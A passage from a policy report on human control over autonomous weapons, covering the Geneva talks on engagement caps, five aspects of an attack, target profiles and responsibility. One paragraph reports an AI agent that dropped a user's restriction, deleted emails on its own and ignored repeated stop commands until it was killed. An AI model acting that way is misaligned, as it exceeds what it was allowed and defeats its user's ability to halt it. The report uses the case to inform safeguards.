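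This is a convincing description of modern air operations, and it shows that the picture of a soldier who looks before firing is romanticised. Czechia argued similarly in Geneva that human judgement can be exercised in legal reviews, in testing and in setting the target profile, not only immediately before each engagement. But the comparison with the pilot fails in one respect. The process behind a planned air strike ends with a particular building, which people have examined. For the twelve munitions it ends with a profile, a boundary and a time limit. No analyst has examined the vehicle that the seventh munition will hit, so even a long process involving many people does not guarantee that anyone examines the specific target.

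Others would replace control with command. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) starts from operations that move too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive. It proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to set out their medical treatment in case they lose the ability to decide. Commanders would deliberate beforehand, record what the weapon may do in which circumstances, and take responsibility for what it does within those terms. A written directive would support accountability by giving investigators something to examine. But unlike a patient's directive, a commander's would govern other people's lives. Medical directives also run into trouble when something happens that the patient didn't foresee, and unforeseen events are common in war.

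The word "command" may also be misleading. A general who orders a battalion to clear a valley doesn't judge every attack in it, and IHL has never required that. This works because the captains and sergeants below the general are people too, who must judge their own attacks and refuse plainly unlawful orders. If munitions replace them, the general has to make all those legal judgements when giving the order. For this reason, Roff and Moyes treat autonomous weapons as tools and hold the person who uses them accountable.

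### The cap on the number of engagements

Negotiators in Geneva never defined the size of an attack, but for a time their draft addressed the number of strikes that might follow from one human decision. Under the December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS, states should limit the scale of an operation, including "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". Limits on duration and area restrict the number of strikes only indirectly, since a fast weapon can strike many times in ten minutes. Each state could choose its own limit on engagements, however high.

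The ICRC urged governments in August 2026 to keep the draft's detailed control measures. The chair nevertheless proposed deleting the reference to engagements. On 1 September he explained that he wanted to streamline the text, and that delegations did not agree that they needed the reference when the same sentence already limited the scale of the operation.

Turkey supported him on practical grounds, saying that in coordinated operations with many platforms, fixing the number of engagements in advance is neither meaningful nor practicable. The twelve munitions illustrate the difficulty. Each destroys itself when it strikes, so a cap of one engagement per munition would change nothing. A cap of four for the whole group would require the munitions to share a count of strikes by radio, which an enemy could prevent by jamming their links.

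Germany and South Korea thought that "scale" already covered the number. Czechia argued that a count alone is a poor indicator of whether a use complies with IHL, and Spain agreed. Italy doubted that a cap would be an effective form of control and thought it could lead to a proliferation of systems, presumably because a force barred from letting one weapon strike ten times could send ten weapons instead. Russia also welcomed the deletion.

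Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations campaigning for a treaty, "struggled to see" why a state that wished to uphold the law would not consider limiting the number of engagements. It thought a system able to carry out an unlimited number was neither lawful nor acceptable. Egypt called the limit one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could quantify and verify. Ireland valued it because a judgement made once, before activation, means less the longer a weapon operates. Portugal, Mexico and Human Rights Watch also wanted to keep the limit, though Mexico was willing to seek wording that let states set their own.

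Czechia is right that a low number proves nothing. A cap of eleven would not have saved the family beside the minor radar unless that strike came last. But the argument is stronger against a fixed international threshold than against the December wording, which would let a navy set a high number for missile defence and a low one for a drone over farmland. Unlike a time limit, a cap would also make the weapon stop after the permitted number of strikes until a person authorises more, and that person can take account of what the earlier strikes did. For a weapon that can fire repeatedly, this is the closest any Geneva draft came to specifying how much one judgement may cover.

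Ireland proposed a broader safeguard on the same day. However people exercised control, they would have to retain the judgement needed to determine that the weapon's effects would comply with IHL, and the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Austria, which did not accept that a single prior authorisation was enough, saw the proposal as a possible compromise. Germany liked most of it but suggested cutting the quoted phrase, because readers might think it required constant oversight. Without that phrase, a state could argue that one judgement at launch was enough.

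UNODA (2026) lists a further draft dated 3 September, and the Group adopted its final report the next day. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair mentioned "relevant measures" on control and human judgement when he presented the report to the Convention's members, but he did not go through them. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes what was removed from the final version, including the references to design and development and to the weapons' predictability and reliability. Neither account mentions the number of engagements, so it is unclear whether its deletion stood. If it did, supporters of a cap have to rely on whatever limit on scale remains, and each state can decide for itself whether that limit includes a count. They may try again, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*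 (Løvold, 2026) reports that the next talks will also run by consensus, so any one of the states that welcomed the deletion could keep a cap out.

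## Five aspects of an attack and who settles each

A rule that requires someone to judge every attack also has to specify what that person must settle about it. An attack has five aspects that people can settle or leave unsettled. In an air strike on a radar vehicle, for example, they are:

- why someone uses force, meaning the purpose it is supposed to serve, such as clearing a route for friendly aircraft;
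- how, meaning the kind and amount of force, such as one bomb that explodes on impact;
- who or what is harmed, meaning everyone and everything the force kills, injures or damages, such as the vehicle, its crew and a farmer walking past;
- when, meaning the moment the force takes effect, such as ten past two, even if the crew took off at noon;
- where, meaning the place it takes effect, such as a lay-by on a mountain road.

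"Who or what is harmed" is wider than "what the attacker aims at". The pilot aims at the vehicle, but the farmer may die too. IHL addresses the two in separate rules, distinction and proportionality. Even a weapon that targets only objects can kill people. Lundgren and Wood give the example of debris from an intercepted target falling on an inhabited area.

Autonomous weapons add another gap, between what the attacker intends to hit and what the machine treats as a target. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes, illustrates this with land mines. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than about 150 kilograms. The people who lay them intend to hit soldiers and tanks, but most two-year-olds are heavy enough to set off the first kind, and any tractor is heavy enough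 to set off the second.

### Where the list comes from

This list of five is an analytical tool that combines several lists, each divided differently. No treaty contains it, and no single publication appears to have introduced it. The closest list is in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to diplomats by Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. There, control covers "when, where and how weapons are used", what or whom people use them against, and the effects. The wording comes from a 2015 paper by Article 36.

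That list also has five items, but it separates the target from the effects and omits the purpose. Nobody can judge proportionality without knowing the purpose, because the military advantage depends on it. The omission is understandable, though, since the debate has mostly been about machines that select targets and hardly at all about machines that choose a war's purpose. Roff and Moyes do include the purpose, saying that the user of a weapon should understand the outcome sought, the technology and the context in which it will operate.

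In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook calls the standard of meaningful human control useless without further refinement and proposes to test weapons for time, geography and discernment. This list is also partial. It covers when and where an attack happens but has no separate factor for purpose or for the amount of force.

The 2020 SIPRI and ICRC report uses similar words, but to describe how people exercise control. Boulanin and colleagues organise their practical guidance under the headings "who and what", "when" and "how". "Who" refers to the weapon's users, "when" to the stage at which people exercise control, and "how" to the type and degree of control. The two uses of "when" are easy to confuse. A government asked when humans control a weapon can truthfully answer "before launch" without saying when the weapon will strike.

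### Fixed, bounded and open

An aspect is fixed if a person settles it exactly. It is bounded if a person sets limits and the machine settles it within them, and open if no person sets a real limit. This report uses these three terms only to compare weapons, and they aren't established in law or in the literature. "Exactly" means as exactly as ordinary weapons allow, so the place is still fixed if a bomb lands three metres from its aim point.

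It is harder to say what makes a limit real. Wood (2026) observes that a weapon with a range of five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away. That range is a real limit for the city, but not for a village two miles from the launcher. A reasonable test is whether the limit excludes harm that could well happen without it. Under the legal standard that Boulanin and colleagues offer, the user needs reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects and the ability to limit them as IHL requires. A boundary around half a country would rarely provide either.

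Saying that the machine settles an aspect is often a simplification. A Harpy attacks a radar that is transmitting, so the radar's crew helps determine when it strikes by switching the radar on. Similarly, a ship's captain unknowingly settles when a mine explodes by sailing into it.

The degrees also don't measure whether an attack is lawful. A pilot who deliberately bombs a hospital may have fixed the purpose, the bomb, the building, the time and the place, but has still committed a war crime. Wood discusses the opposite case, arguing that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the weapon, though not over where each bullet lands, and exercises that control negligently. Described by aspect, the shooter fixes how and when but leaves open where the bullets land and whom they hit. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second makes the risk to people nearby clearer.

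### Six existing weapons

The grades in the table apply to one typical use of each weapon. The table divides "who or what is harmed" into the target and bystanders, because people often settle one much more tightly than the other.

| Weapon and use | Why | How | Harmed: target | Harmed: bystanders | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb dropped on a building | fixed | fixed | fixed | bounded | fixed | fixed |
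| Cruise missile sent to a building's coordinates | fixed | fixed | fixed | bounded | fixed | fixed |
| Contact mine moored in an open shipping lane | fixed | fixed | open | open | open | fixed |
| Close-in gun defending a ship | fixed | bounded | bounded | bounded | bounded | bounded |
| Loitering munition searching for radars | fixed | fixed | bounded | bounded | bounded | bounded |
| Pilot's strike on a building that software recommended | fixed | fixed | fixed | bounded | fixed | fixed |

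The purpose is fixed in every row because people choose it, though they can make it more or less specific.

With a laser-guided bomb, someone points a laser at a building and the bomb steers towards the reflection. A person chooses the building, the moment and the place, but can only limit the risk to bystanders. The crew can choose a smaller bomb, or move the laser spot away if a bus pulls up, but cannot see who is inside the building. Article 36 classes ordinary aircraft bombs and artillery shells as weapons that apply force to a "where and when". The commander judges that the target will be at a certain place at a certain time and directs force there.

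Saxon (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that cruise missiles fly great distances to targets that a human chain of command has identified, selected and approved. The grades are the same as for the bomb, but they rest on older information, because there may be nobody watching the building while the missile is in flight. Coordinates also specify a place rather than an object, so if the target were a rocket launcher that had since driven off, the missile would hit whatever was there instead.

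The people who lay a contact mine settle its purpose, its explosive charge and its position. After that, it explodes when any hull touches it, whether a destroyer's or a ferry's, for as long as it stays live. The ICRC reports that a speaker at its 2016 expert meeting described precautions for more modern sea mines, including states telling one another where they have laid mines and some types shutting down after a maximum number of weeks. Such precautions could change the open grades to bounded, even though the mine would still explode in the same way.

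Saxon's example of a close-in gun is the Phalanx, which the US Navy describes as performing its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and "kill assessment". The crew decides when to switch it on and what it is for. How it attacks is bounded, because the gun assesses whether it has destroyed the target and so helps determine how much it fires. The gun's range around a moving ship bounds where it can attack.

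The ICRC meeting discussed how operators of C-RAM, a system that defends land bases against rockets, artillery and mortars, limit the danger to bystanders. They keep its computer updated with civilian flight paths, which it uses to calculate where it may fire, and its rounds destroy themselves if they miss. A speaker said that nobody had reported any civilian harm from it in the previous eleven years. But limits on the target can fail. Another speaker said that Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats.

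Saxon writes that the last human decision in a Harpy attack is to launch it. The manufacturer told Saxon, however, that a person is always involved in acquiring the target, although it advertised the Harpy as detecting and attacking radars autonomously. If the manufacturer is right, the target, time and place would be fixed or nearly so. The Hero 30, a loitering munition with a flight time of 30 minutes, worked this way in 2016, with a person selecting its targets.

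The last row has the same grades as the first. Saxon describes pilots on pre-planned missions who check that their weapons have the right coordinates and seem to work, and then drop them. The chain of command is responsible for ensuring that the target is correct. If software recommended the building, it did so before these steps, and a person still approved the target. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, argue that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control even though everything the pilot knows about it comes from sensors and computers. By that reasoning, a person does not give up control merely by acting on a machine's information.

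However, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the United States as arguing that an operator might control "every aspect of a weapon system" and still exercise little judgement, if all the operator does is press a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes. The grades therefore record who formally settles an aspect, not whether that person thought about it.

### What a single scale of autonomy loses

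Three degrees for each of five aspects give 243 possible profiles. Grading the target and bystanders separately, as the table does, raises the number to 729. Some of these profiles would describe strange weapons, but the plausible ones still far outnumber the three positions of in, on and out of the loop.

Participants at the ICRC meeting debated whether autonomy is a binary feature or a sliding scale. A sliding scale has more positions, but it still gives the same position to different profiles. Suppose a fixed aspect earns two points, a bounded aspect one and an open aspect none, and "who or what is harmed" takes the looser of its two grades. The totals run from 0 to 10, so the 243 profiles share eleven scores. Of these profiles, 51 score five and 45 score six.

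| Use | Why | How | Harmed | When | Where | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact mine in an open shipping lane | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Close-in gun defending a ship | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Twelve loitering munitions over 400 square kilometres | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| One loitering munition searching for radars | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The mine and the gun get the same score, although the mine may sink a ferry years after the war and the gun fires at incoming missiles while its crew has it switched on. A regulator would have to allow both with a pass mark of six or ban both with a pass mark of seven. Weighting the aspects differently could give the two weapons different scores, but negotiators would then have to agree how much control over place makes up for a lack of control over time, so they might as well write limits on place and time directly.

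The twelve munitions score one point less than a single munition of the same type because the commander does not know how many of them will strike. A profile therefore describes a particular use of a weapon, and the same model can have several profiles. The five aspects do not capture everything. "Bounded" covers both tight and loose limits, so the gun and the twelve munitions have the same profile even though the gun is limited to the sky around a ship and the munitions to 400 square kilometres of inhabited land.

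Official categories also group together weapons with very different profiles. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, examined the US Department of Defense's category of "semi-autonomous" weapons. People must select the targets, or at least specific groups of targets, but the weapon can determine the means and timing of the attack. The category could therefore include both a bomb whose crew sets every detail of the attack and a missile that determines when to strike.

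Some writers have tried to divide autonomy into parts. Roff told the ICRC meeting that the autonomy of missiles and loitering munitions depends on whether they can independently move, identify targets, and set goals or launch attacks. Lundgren and Wood treat autonomy as a sliding scale and would state its level for each function. Either approach is better than one label for a whole weapon. But both describe what the machine can do, and two munitions with identical abilities can have very different limits on time and place.

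### How the aspects depend on one another

Limiting one aspect of an attack can also limit another. Suppose that forty civilian lorries with dish aerials, which the twelve munitions might mistake for radar vehicles, are spread evenly over the 400 square kilometres. If the commander confines the search to two square kilometres, the expected number of lorries in the search area falls from forty to 0.2.

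Suppose those two square kilometres are a fenced hilltop, where scouts have seen one radar vehicle, its crew and nobody else. The target profile is as broad as before, but only one object on the hilltop fits it. By limiting the attack to this hilltop, the commander has almost fixed who and what it can harm.

Wood describes the same technique with an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or release it only at night, when farmers have stopped work but enemy tanks are still deployed.

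This works only if someone knows what the place contains. Drawing a small square around an unexamined part of a town makes it easier to find out who is there, but someone still has to find out. That knowledge also goes out of date. A visitor could drive up to the hilltop during the four hours, for example, so a limit on place usually needs a short time limit too. The effect of the time of day also depends on the place, because at night there are fewer people in the fields and more in the blocks of flats.

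The dependence is weaker in the other direction, because choosing the target need not settle where the strike happens. Suppose the munitions could recognise one particular radar vehicle and the commander programmed them to strike only that. If the search area is square, each side is 20 kilometres long, and a vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can cross it in forty minutes. Over four hours it could stop almost anywhere, including beside the flats. The commander would have complied with a rule that people must choose the target, without settling when or where the strike happens or which bystanders it harms.

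Even a weapon sent to a stationary target can do harm elsewhere. A speaker at the ICRC meeting imagined a ground robot that is strictly limited in what it may attack but free to choose any route, and that harms civilians by driving through a village on the way.

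## Why force is used and how

The purpose of an attack matters a good deal in law, though it may seem to need the least attention because people set it in all six weapon uses compared above.

### The purpose as military advantage

IHL addresses the purpose of an attack through the concept of "military advantage", meaning what the attacker expects to gain. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, this advantage is part of the test for whether an object is a military objective. The protocol's proportionality rule weighs the advantage against the expected harm to civilians. Under Article 57, an attacker choosing between objectives that offer a similar advantage must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least.

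Whoever decides the purpose of an attack therefore decides one side of the proportionality balance. Suppose one of the twelve munitions detects a radar vehicle beside a farm where two people are working. If the commander wants the radars out of action because friendly aircraft will fly past at three o'clock, destroying this one may save an aircrew, and the strike may be proportionate. If the aim is only to reduce the enemy's number of radars over the winter, the attack could wait until the vehicle leaves the farm, and two expected deaths would be hard to justify.

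The purpose of an attack can also lapse while a weapon is still searching. Suppose headquarters cancels the flight at two o'clock. Destroying a radar that afternoon would now achieve less, so a strike that would have been proportionate at noon may be disproportionate by half past two. Anyone who learns of the change and can still recall the munitions must do so if the civilian harm would now be excessive. Without a recall, the munitions carry on, because they respond to the radar's signal, which the cancellation doesn't change.

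### From a political aim to a mission file

Several levels of command usually contribute to the purpose of an attack. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), a policy report, describes how a political aim becomes military objectives at the strategic level, concrete tasks at the operational level and orders to particular units at the tactical level. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, follow an analysis that divides the process into 24 stages, from the decision to go to war to the execution of an attack. At each level, people use the information available to them to refine or redirect an earlier command, so no single person makes all the moral decisions.

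For the twelve munitions, the chain might look like this:

| Level | What people decide there | What reaches the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Government | stop the bombardment of a border town | nothing |
| Strategic command | gain control of the air over the border province | nothing |
| Operational command | open a corridor for aircraft at three o'clock | nothing |
| Tactical command | destroy the radars that cover the corridor | a target profile, a boundary and a time limit |

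Armies have long faced a similar loss of information between people. A written order usually gives the purpose along with the task, so that subordinates who lose contact can judge whether the task still makes sense. A captain ordered to destroy the radars "so that aircraft can pass at three" would stop, or at least ask, on hearing that the flight had been cancelled. The munition cannot use such a clause, so nobody puts it in the mission file.

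Haste can weaken the connection between a target and the purpose of the attack, even when people select the target. The 2020 policy report distinguishes deliberate targeting from dynamic targeting, which armed forces use when they identify a target too late for the full process. Dynamic targeting leaves less time for analysis, and probably less time to check whether the target still serves the purpose set by higher command. A munition that searches for targets also finds them late, and no officer makes even a hurried check.

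### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to state what it takes for a machine to keep serving the purposes of the people behind it. The best-known attempt is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, according to which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats the weapon as part of that process and derives two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

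One condition is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or the facts were different, the system would behave differently. This is stricter than requiring good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

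The other condition is *tracing*. At least one of the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

The twelve munitions track some of the commander's reasons but not others. If the vehicle beside the farm had been a tractor, the munition would have flown on, as the commander would wish. But it would dive whether the farm was empty or had twenty people in it, and whether or not headquarters had cancelled the flight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can arrange the surroundings so that the difficult case doesn't arise, rather than requiring the machine to cope with every such difference. A city, for example, might give driverless cars and cyclists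 separate lanes. A munition that cannot respond to bystanders would meet the condition reasonably well on the fenced hilltop in the earlier example, but not over 400 square kilometres of inhabited land.

Tracing depends on what the people involved know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before releasing a weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with IHL in that place, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders will manage all this merely because official procedures require it.

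Suppose the engineer who trained the munitions' recognition software knows that it confuses some civilian lorries with radar vehicles, but assumes that commanders will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility for the release but overestimates the software, because the training course never covered this weakness. Both may have acted in good faith, but tracing fails because neither has both an understanding of the software and a sense of responsibility for the release.

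Critics can object that the account doesn't specify whose reasons a system must track. The reasons could be a legislator's or a designer's, so a munition that won't cross a boundary set by law might be under human control even as it frustrates the commander who launched it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and say that people first have to decide which reasons are relevant and may disagree. Under IHL, military advantage and civilian harm are always relevant to an attack, which answers part of the question.

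They also accept that a system can track bad reasons. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with IHL to gain an advantage from an unlawful attack, the weapon meets both conditions. This result is acceptable because the conditions test for control, and a commander who controls an unlawful attack is plainly to blame for it.

Wood (2026) rejects tracking altogether. A thermostat cannot respond to reasons, yet the person who sets it controls the temperature of the room. If that person forgets to turn up the heating before a meeting with a colleague whom the cold makes ill, Wood blames the person but sees no loss of control. Wood's view is the same even if the person can change the setting only early in the morning. Wood also points out that international law doesn't require weapons to track reasons, because nobody expects weapons to make decisions.

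The legal point is correct. The thermostat example is less persuasive, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to people and machines together. Someone who notices the visitor and turns up the heating supplies the response that the device lacks. If the thermostat is set in the morning, it matters whether the person could have known about the visit by then. If the meeting was in their diary, the failure is negligent. The commander who releases the munitions at noon has no comparable way of knowing who will be at the farm at three.

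### The choice of means

Article 57 also governs how attackers carry out an attack. They must choose means (the weapons) and methods (the ways of using them) with civilian harm in mind, so they have to compare the options that would achieve the purpose by how much each endangers civilians.

Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case described by an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, approach or enter it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Withdrawing is probably safest for any families inside, but it is an option only if the soldiers' purpose is to get away rather than hold the street. A machine that chose between these options would need information about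 that purpose and some way of weighing the soldiers' safety against the families'.

The choices a loitering munition might make are smaller, and engineers could automate them more easily:

- **Munition.** If a force releases large and small warheads together, software could decide which one goes to which target. People can rule out some results by loading less in the first place. Wood notes that a weapon with a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building.
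- **Angle.** The direction of the dive affects where the munition lands if it overshoots, which could be an empty field or a farmhouse.
- **Fuse.** A warhead that bursts above the ground generally scatters fragments more widely than one that explodes inside the vehicle.
- **Sequence.** The first strike warns the other radar crews, who may drive into a town. Striking the most important radar first might also make some later strikes unnecessary.

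Suppose the engineers program the munition's software to set the angle and the fuse to whichever combination is most likely to destroy the vehicle. The munition will then burst above the ground wherever that raises the chance of destroying the vehicle by even one percentage point, including beside the farm. The engineers may never have intended to disregard civilians, but the software doesn't take them into account. To include them, the engineers would have to specify how much of a reduction in the chance of destroying the vehicle is acceptable to keep a civilian safe. Proportionality requires this kind of judgement, and the engineers' answer would apply at every farm where the munition is used.

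Leaving such choices to software can also protect people. A commander who sets the fuse in advance must use the same setting for hillsides and villages, whereas the munition could compare the likely blast with a map of nearby buildings seconds before impact. Letting the munition choose within limits may therefore be safer than fixing the setting, provided that the limits prevent greater harm. For example, the commander could set the largest effect allowed anywhere in the area and let the munition choose a smaller one.

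### From a full plan to a bare objective

How much a person has decided depends on their instructions as well as on the machine. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) propose five levels of instruction, from a fully specified plan to a bare objective. They devised the levels for civilian hackers. Civilians lose protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, direct participation requires a close causal link to the harm. The civilian must either cause the harm in one step or carry out an integral part of a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation". Saito and colleagues argue that neither test works when a hacker gives autonomous software an objective and leaves it to run, because the software generates the actual operation afterwards.

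The examples concern an attack on a military fuel supply. At Level 1 the hacker specifies the computer, the method of intrusion, the malicious code and the time. At Level 5 the instruction is to "disrupt the fuel distribution capacity of a Russian military logistics network". The table applies the levels to the radars and to the five aspects of an attack.

| Level | What the person specifies | Instruction in the radar example | What passes to the machine |
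|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully specified | target, method and steps | hit this parked vehicle at ten past two, from the north, with a contact fuse | nothing |
| 2. Method-specified | target and type of method | hit this vehicle with a loitering munition | how, within limits; when; where, if the vehicle moves |
| 3. Target-specified | target | put this vehicle out of action | how; when; where, if the vehicle moves |
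| 4. Scope-specified | a class of targets or an area | put the radars in this area out of action | how; when; who or what is harmed and where, within limits |
| 5. Goal-specified | objective | open the air corridor | how, when, where, and who or what is harmed |

The most useful idea to carry over is that the level describes the person's instruction. The same system can run at any of the five levels, and an investigator can read the level from the configuration without waiting to see what the system does. Saito and colleagues treat approval during the operation separately, so a Level 5 system might still require a person's approval before every step. They expect such approval to offer less protection as systems get better at framing the options they present.

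They also suggest that companies hosting AI agents should log the level of each deployment. Hackers could avoid this by running the software on their own computers. Logging may suit armed forces better, because a force that controls its own launch software can record every instruction.

The order of the levels carries over less well. With hacking software, the machine takes over the choice of method before the choice of target. The twelve munitions reverse this order, since they choose targets from a class but their hardware largely fixes the method. They would be at about Level 2 for "how" and Level 4 for "who or what", so a military version would need a separate level for each aspect. It would also need to cover bystanders, whom the scheme omits, and to treat time and place explicitly. The last two levels are also hard to tell apart. In the fuel examples, Level 4 names one installation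 and Level 5 a network of them, which is mainly a difference of size.

### Weapons that change their own mission parameters

Limits on time, place and targets are of little use if the weapon can alter them. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) says states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. The twelve munitions would break this rule if they widened their own search area, extended the four hours or began to accept weaker matches with the profile. Italy supported the rule because weapons that learn after activation might modify the parameters people had entered and attack unintended targets. Wood's defence of unsupervised weapons assumes that people have ultimate control over a weapon's program, which Wood says rules out weapons that learn in the field.

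Participants in the January 2026 consultation were uneasy about the word "significantly", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By the final session the draft used "substantially" instead, and India asked where the threshold lay. New Zealand proposed "materially", so that the rule would cover small changes with a real effect. For example, moving the boundary of the munitions' 400-square-kilometre search area by 300 metres is a tiny change, but it could bring in a village. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair adopted "material" in his revision of 3 September because he found "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous.

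The draft had applied the rule to weapons "while active in an operational context", and on 1 September the chair proposed deleting those words. Germany agreed that a person should authorise any substantial modification, whenever it occurred. Turkey wanted the words restored because, according to the United Nations transcript, it believed a weapon must keep some autonomy to defend itself, navigate safely and complete its mission when an enemy jams its communications or attacks its software.

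The concern is reasonable, but deleting the words does not address it. Weapons lose contact during operations, and the rule would have applied then either way. As an alternative, Turkey also proposed letting a person authorise either the modification or the later use of the modified system. This would help with changes made between missions. But if the link is jammed during a mission, nobody can authorise the later use either, unless approval given at launch is enough.

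A simpler approach is to distinguish between changing the mission's parameters and acting within them. A munition that loses its satellite signal and navigates by comparing the ground with a stored map has not changed its mission. Its users can also plan for a lost link in advance, for instance by having the munition search a smaller area and then destroy itself. Turkey eventually took a similar position. According to the United Nations transcript, before the Group adopted its report, Turkey stated its understanding that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation. Self-protection is more sensitive than navigation because a weapon that protects itself by shooting also chooses a target.

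Software can also lose a limit by accident. Saito and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 involving OpenClaw, a framework for AI agents that carry out tasks on a user's computer. The user told an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act on its own. The agent lost that restriction when it condensed its working memory. It began deleting emails and continued despite repeated commands to stop, until the user physically terminated the process. A weapons tester who checked only whether software could rewrite its settings might miss this kind of failure.

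The rule also protects only limits that somebody has set. A system instructed only to "open the air corridor" has hardly any parameters to modify, so it could choose almost any target without breaking the rule. Any restriction would have to come from the neighbouring provision on limiting the types of targets, the duration and the area.

### Whether people always keep the purpose

A person supplies the objective even at Level 5, but this may not mean that the purpose always stays with people. Wood holds that autonomous weapons execute processes and make no decisions, and that a carefully limited weapon extends its user's will. Wood distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them, and argues that meaningful control depends on the policy loop. As an argument about purpose, this is convincing for the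 twelve munitions, because they cannot replace their purpose with another, although it may lapse.

Software that plans from an objective is different because it fills in the steps between the objective and the target. Given only "open the air corridor", it might calculate that the radars depend on a certain bridge for fuel, and that destroying the bridge at ten past three would help most. The purpose of that attack is to cut off the fuel, a kind of purpose that staff officers used to choose. The commander who typed the objective still knows why the operation is taking place but, unless someone explains the plan, doesn't know what advantage to expect from destroying the bridge, and so cannot weigh it against the lives of the people crossing it. Opening the corridor is too general a reason on its own, since it could justify attacks on half the province.

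Van Diggelen and colleagues would let machines carry out moral decisions that people have already made, but not make new ones. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, or an unmanned vessel that neutralises whatever it classifies as a threat. They admit that the boundary is unclear and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its commands. For example, software that turns "open the air corridor" into an attack on a bridge has a great deal of freedom.

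People therefore always decide the purpose of the operation, but not necessarily the purpose of each attack. A commander who states what each attack should achieve has decided why force is used. Supplying only an objective for the operation at best limits the possible reasons for each attack, and an objective as broad as "win control of the air" hardly limits them. Planning software could still propose destroying the bridge, and an officer who knows the plan for the corridor could then decide whether doing so is worth the expected harm and record the reason.

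Few governments raised this problem in the September debate. Czechia came closest when it included a system's intended purpose among the things people can define before deployment. It also said that indirect control must not become a way to transfer legal judgement to another autonomous system. The December text does not list the purpose among the things states should limit, but it does call for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. That assessment includes proportionality, so a state that followed this provision would need a person to check the purpose the software had generated for each attack.

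## Who or what is harmed

Some organisations want stricter rules on who or what an autonomous weapon may strike than on any other aspect of an attack. Their proposals include a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. They argue mainly from the limits of what a target profile can describe.

### How a target profile works

To build a target profile, engineers look for traits that a sensor can measure and that the intended target has but most other things lack. Suppose the twelve loitering munitions search for radar vehicles by their outline, antenna and warm generator. Few radar vehicles match the profile exactly, because crews park them under trees and cover them with camouflage nets, so the engineers also set how close the match must be before a munition dives. A looser setting finds more radar vehicles but also causes munitions to dive at more lorries.

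Two radar vehicles of the same model produce nearly the same sensor readings, so the profile cannot distinguish the one that scouts saw yesterday from the other. Adding traits to the profile narrows the category, but unless the engineers find a trait that only one vehicle has, the commander has still chosen a category rather than a particular vehicle, and a munition will strike the first member it detects.

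According to the ICRC's position paper of December 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues*, a weapon's performance depends on the accuracy of its sensor and strike and the reliability of its software and fuse. Engineers can measure all of these on a test range. Performance also depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, which testing cannot establish. People make that judgement when they write the profile, perhaps years before anyone knows where an army will use the weapon.

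### Correct matches that are wrong targets

Suppose friendly troops capture one of the radar vehicles at one o'clock and drive it back towards their own lines. Its outline, antenna and generator haven't changed, so a munition could dive on it without malfunctioning and kill the soldiers who captured it. Or suppose the enemy crew has abandoned a wrecked vehicle and a farmer is stripping it for parts. The vehicle may still match the profile, but destroying it would probably bring no military advantage, in which case it is no longer a military objective.

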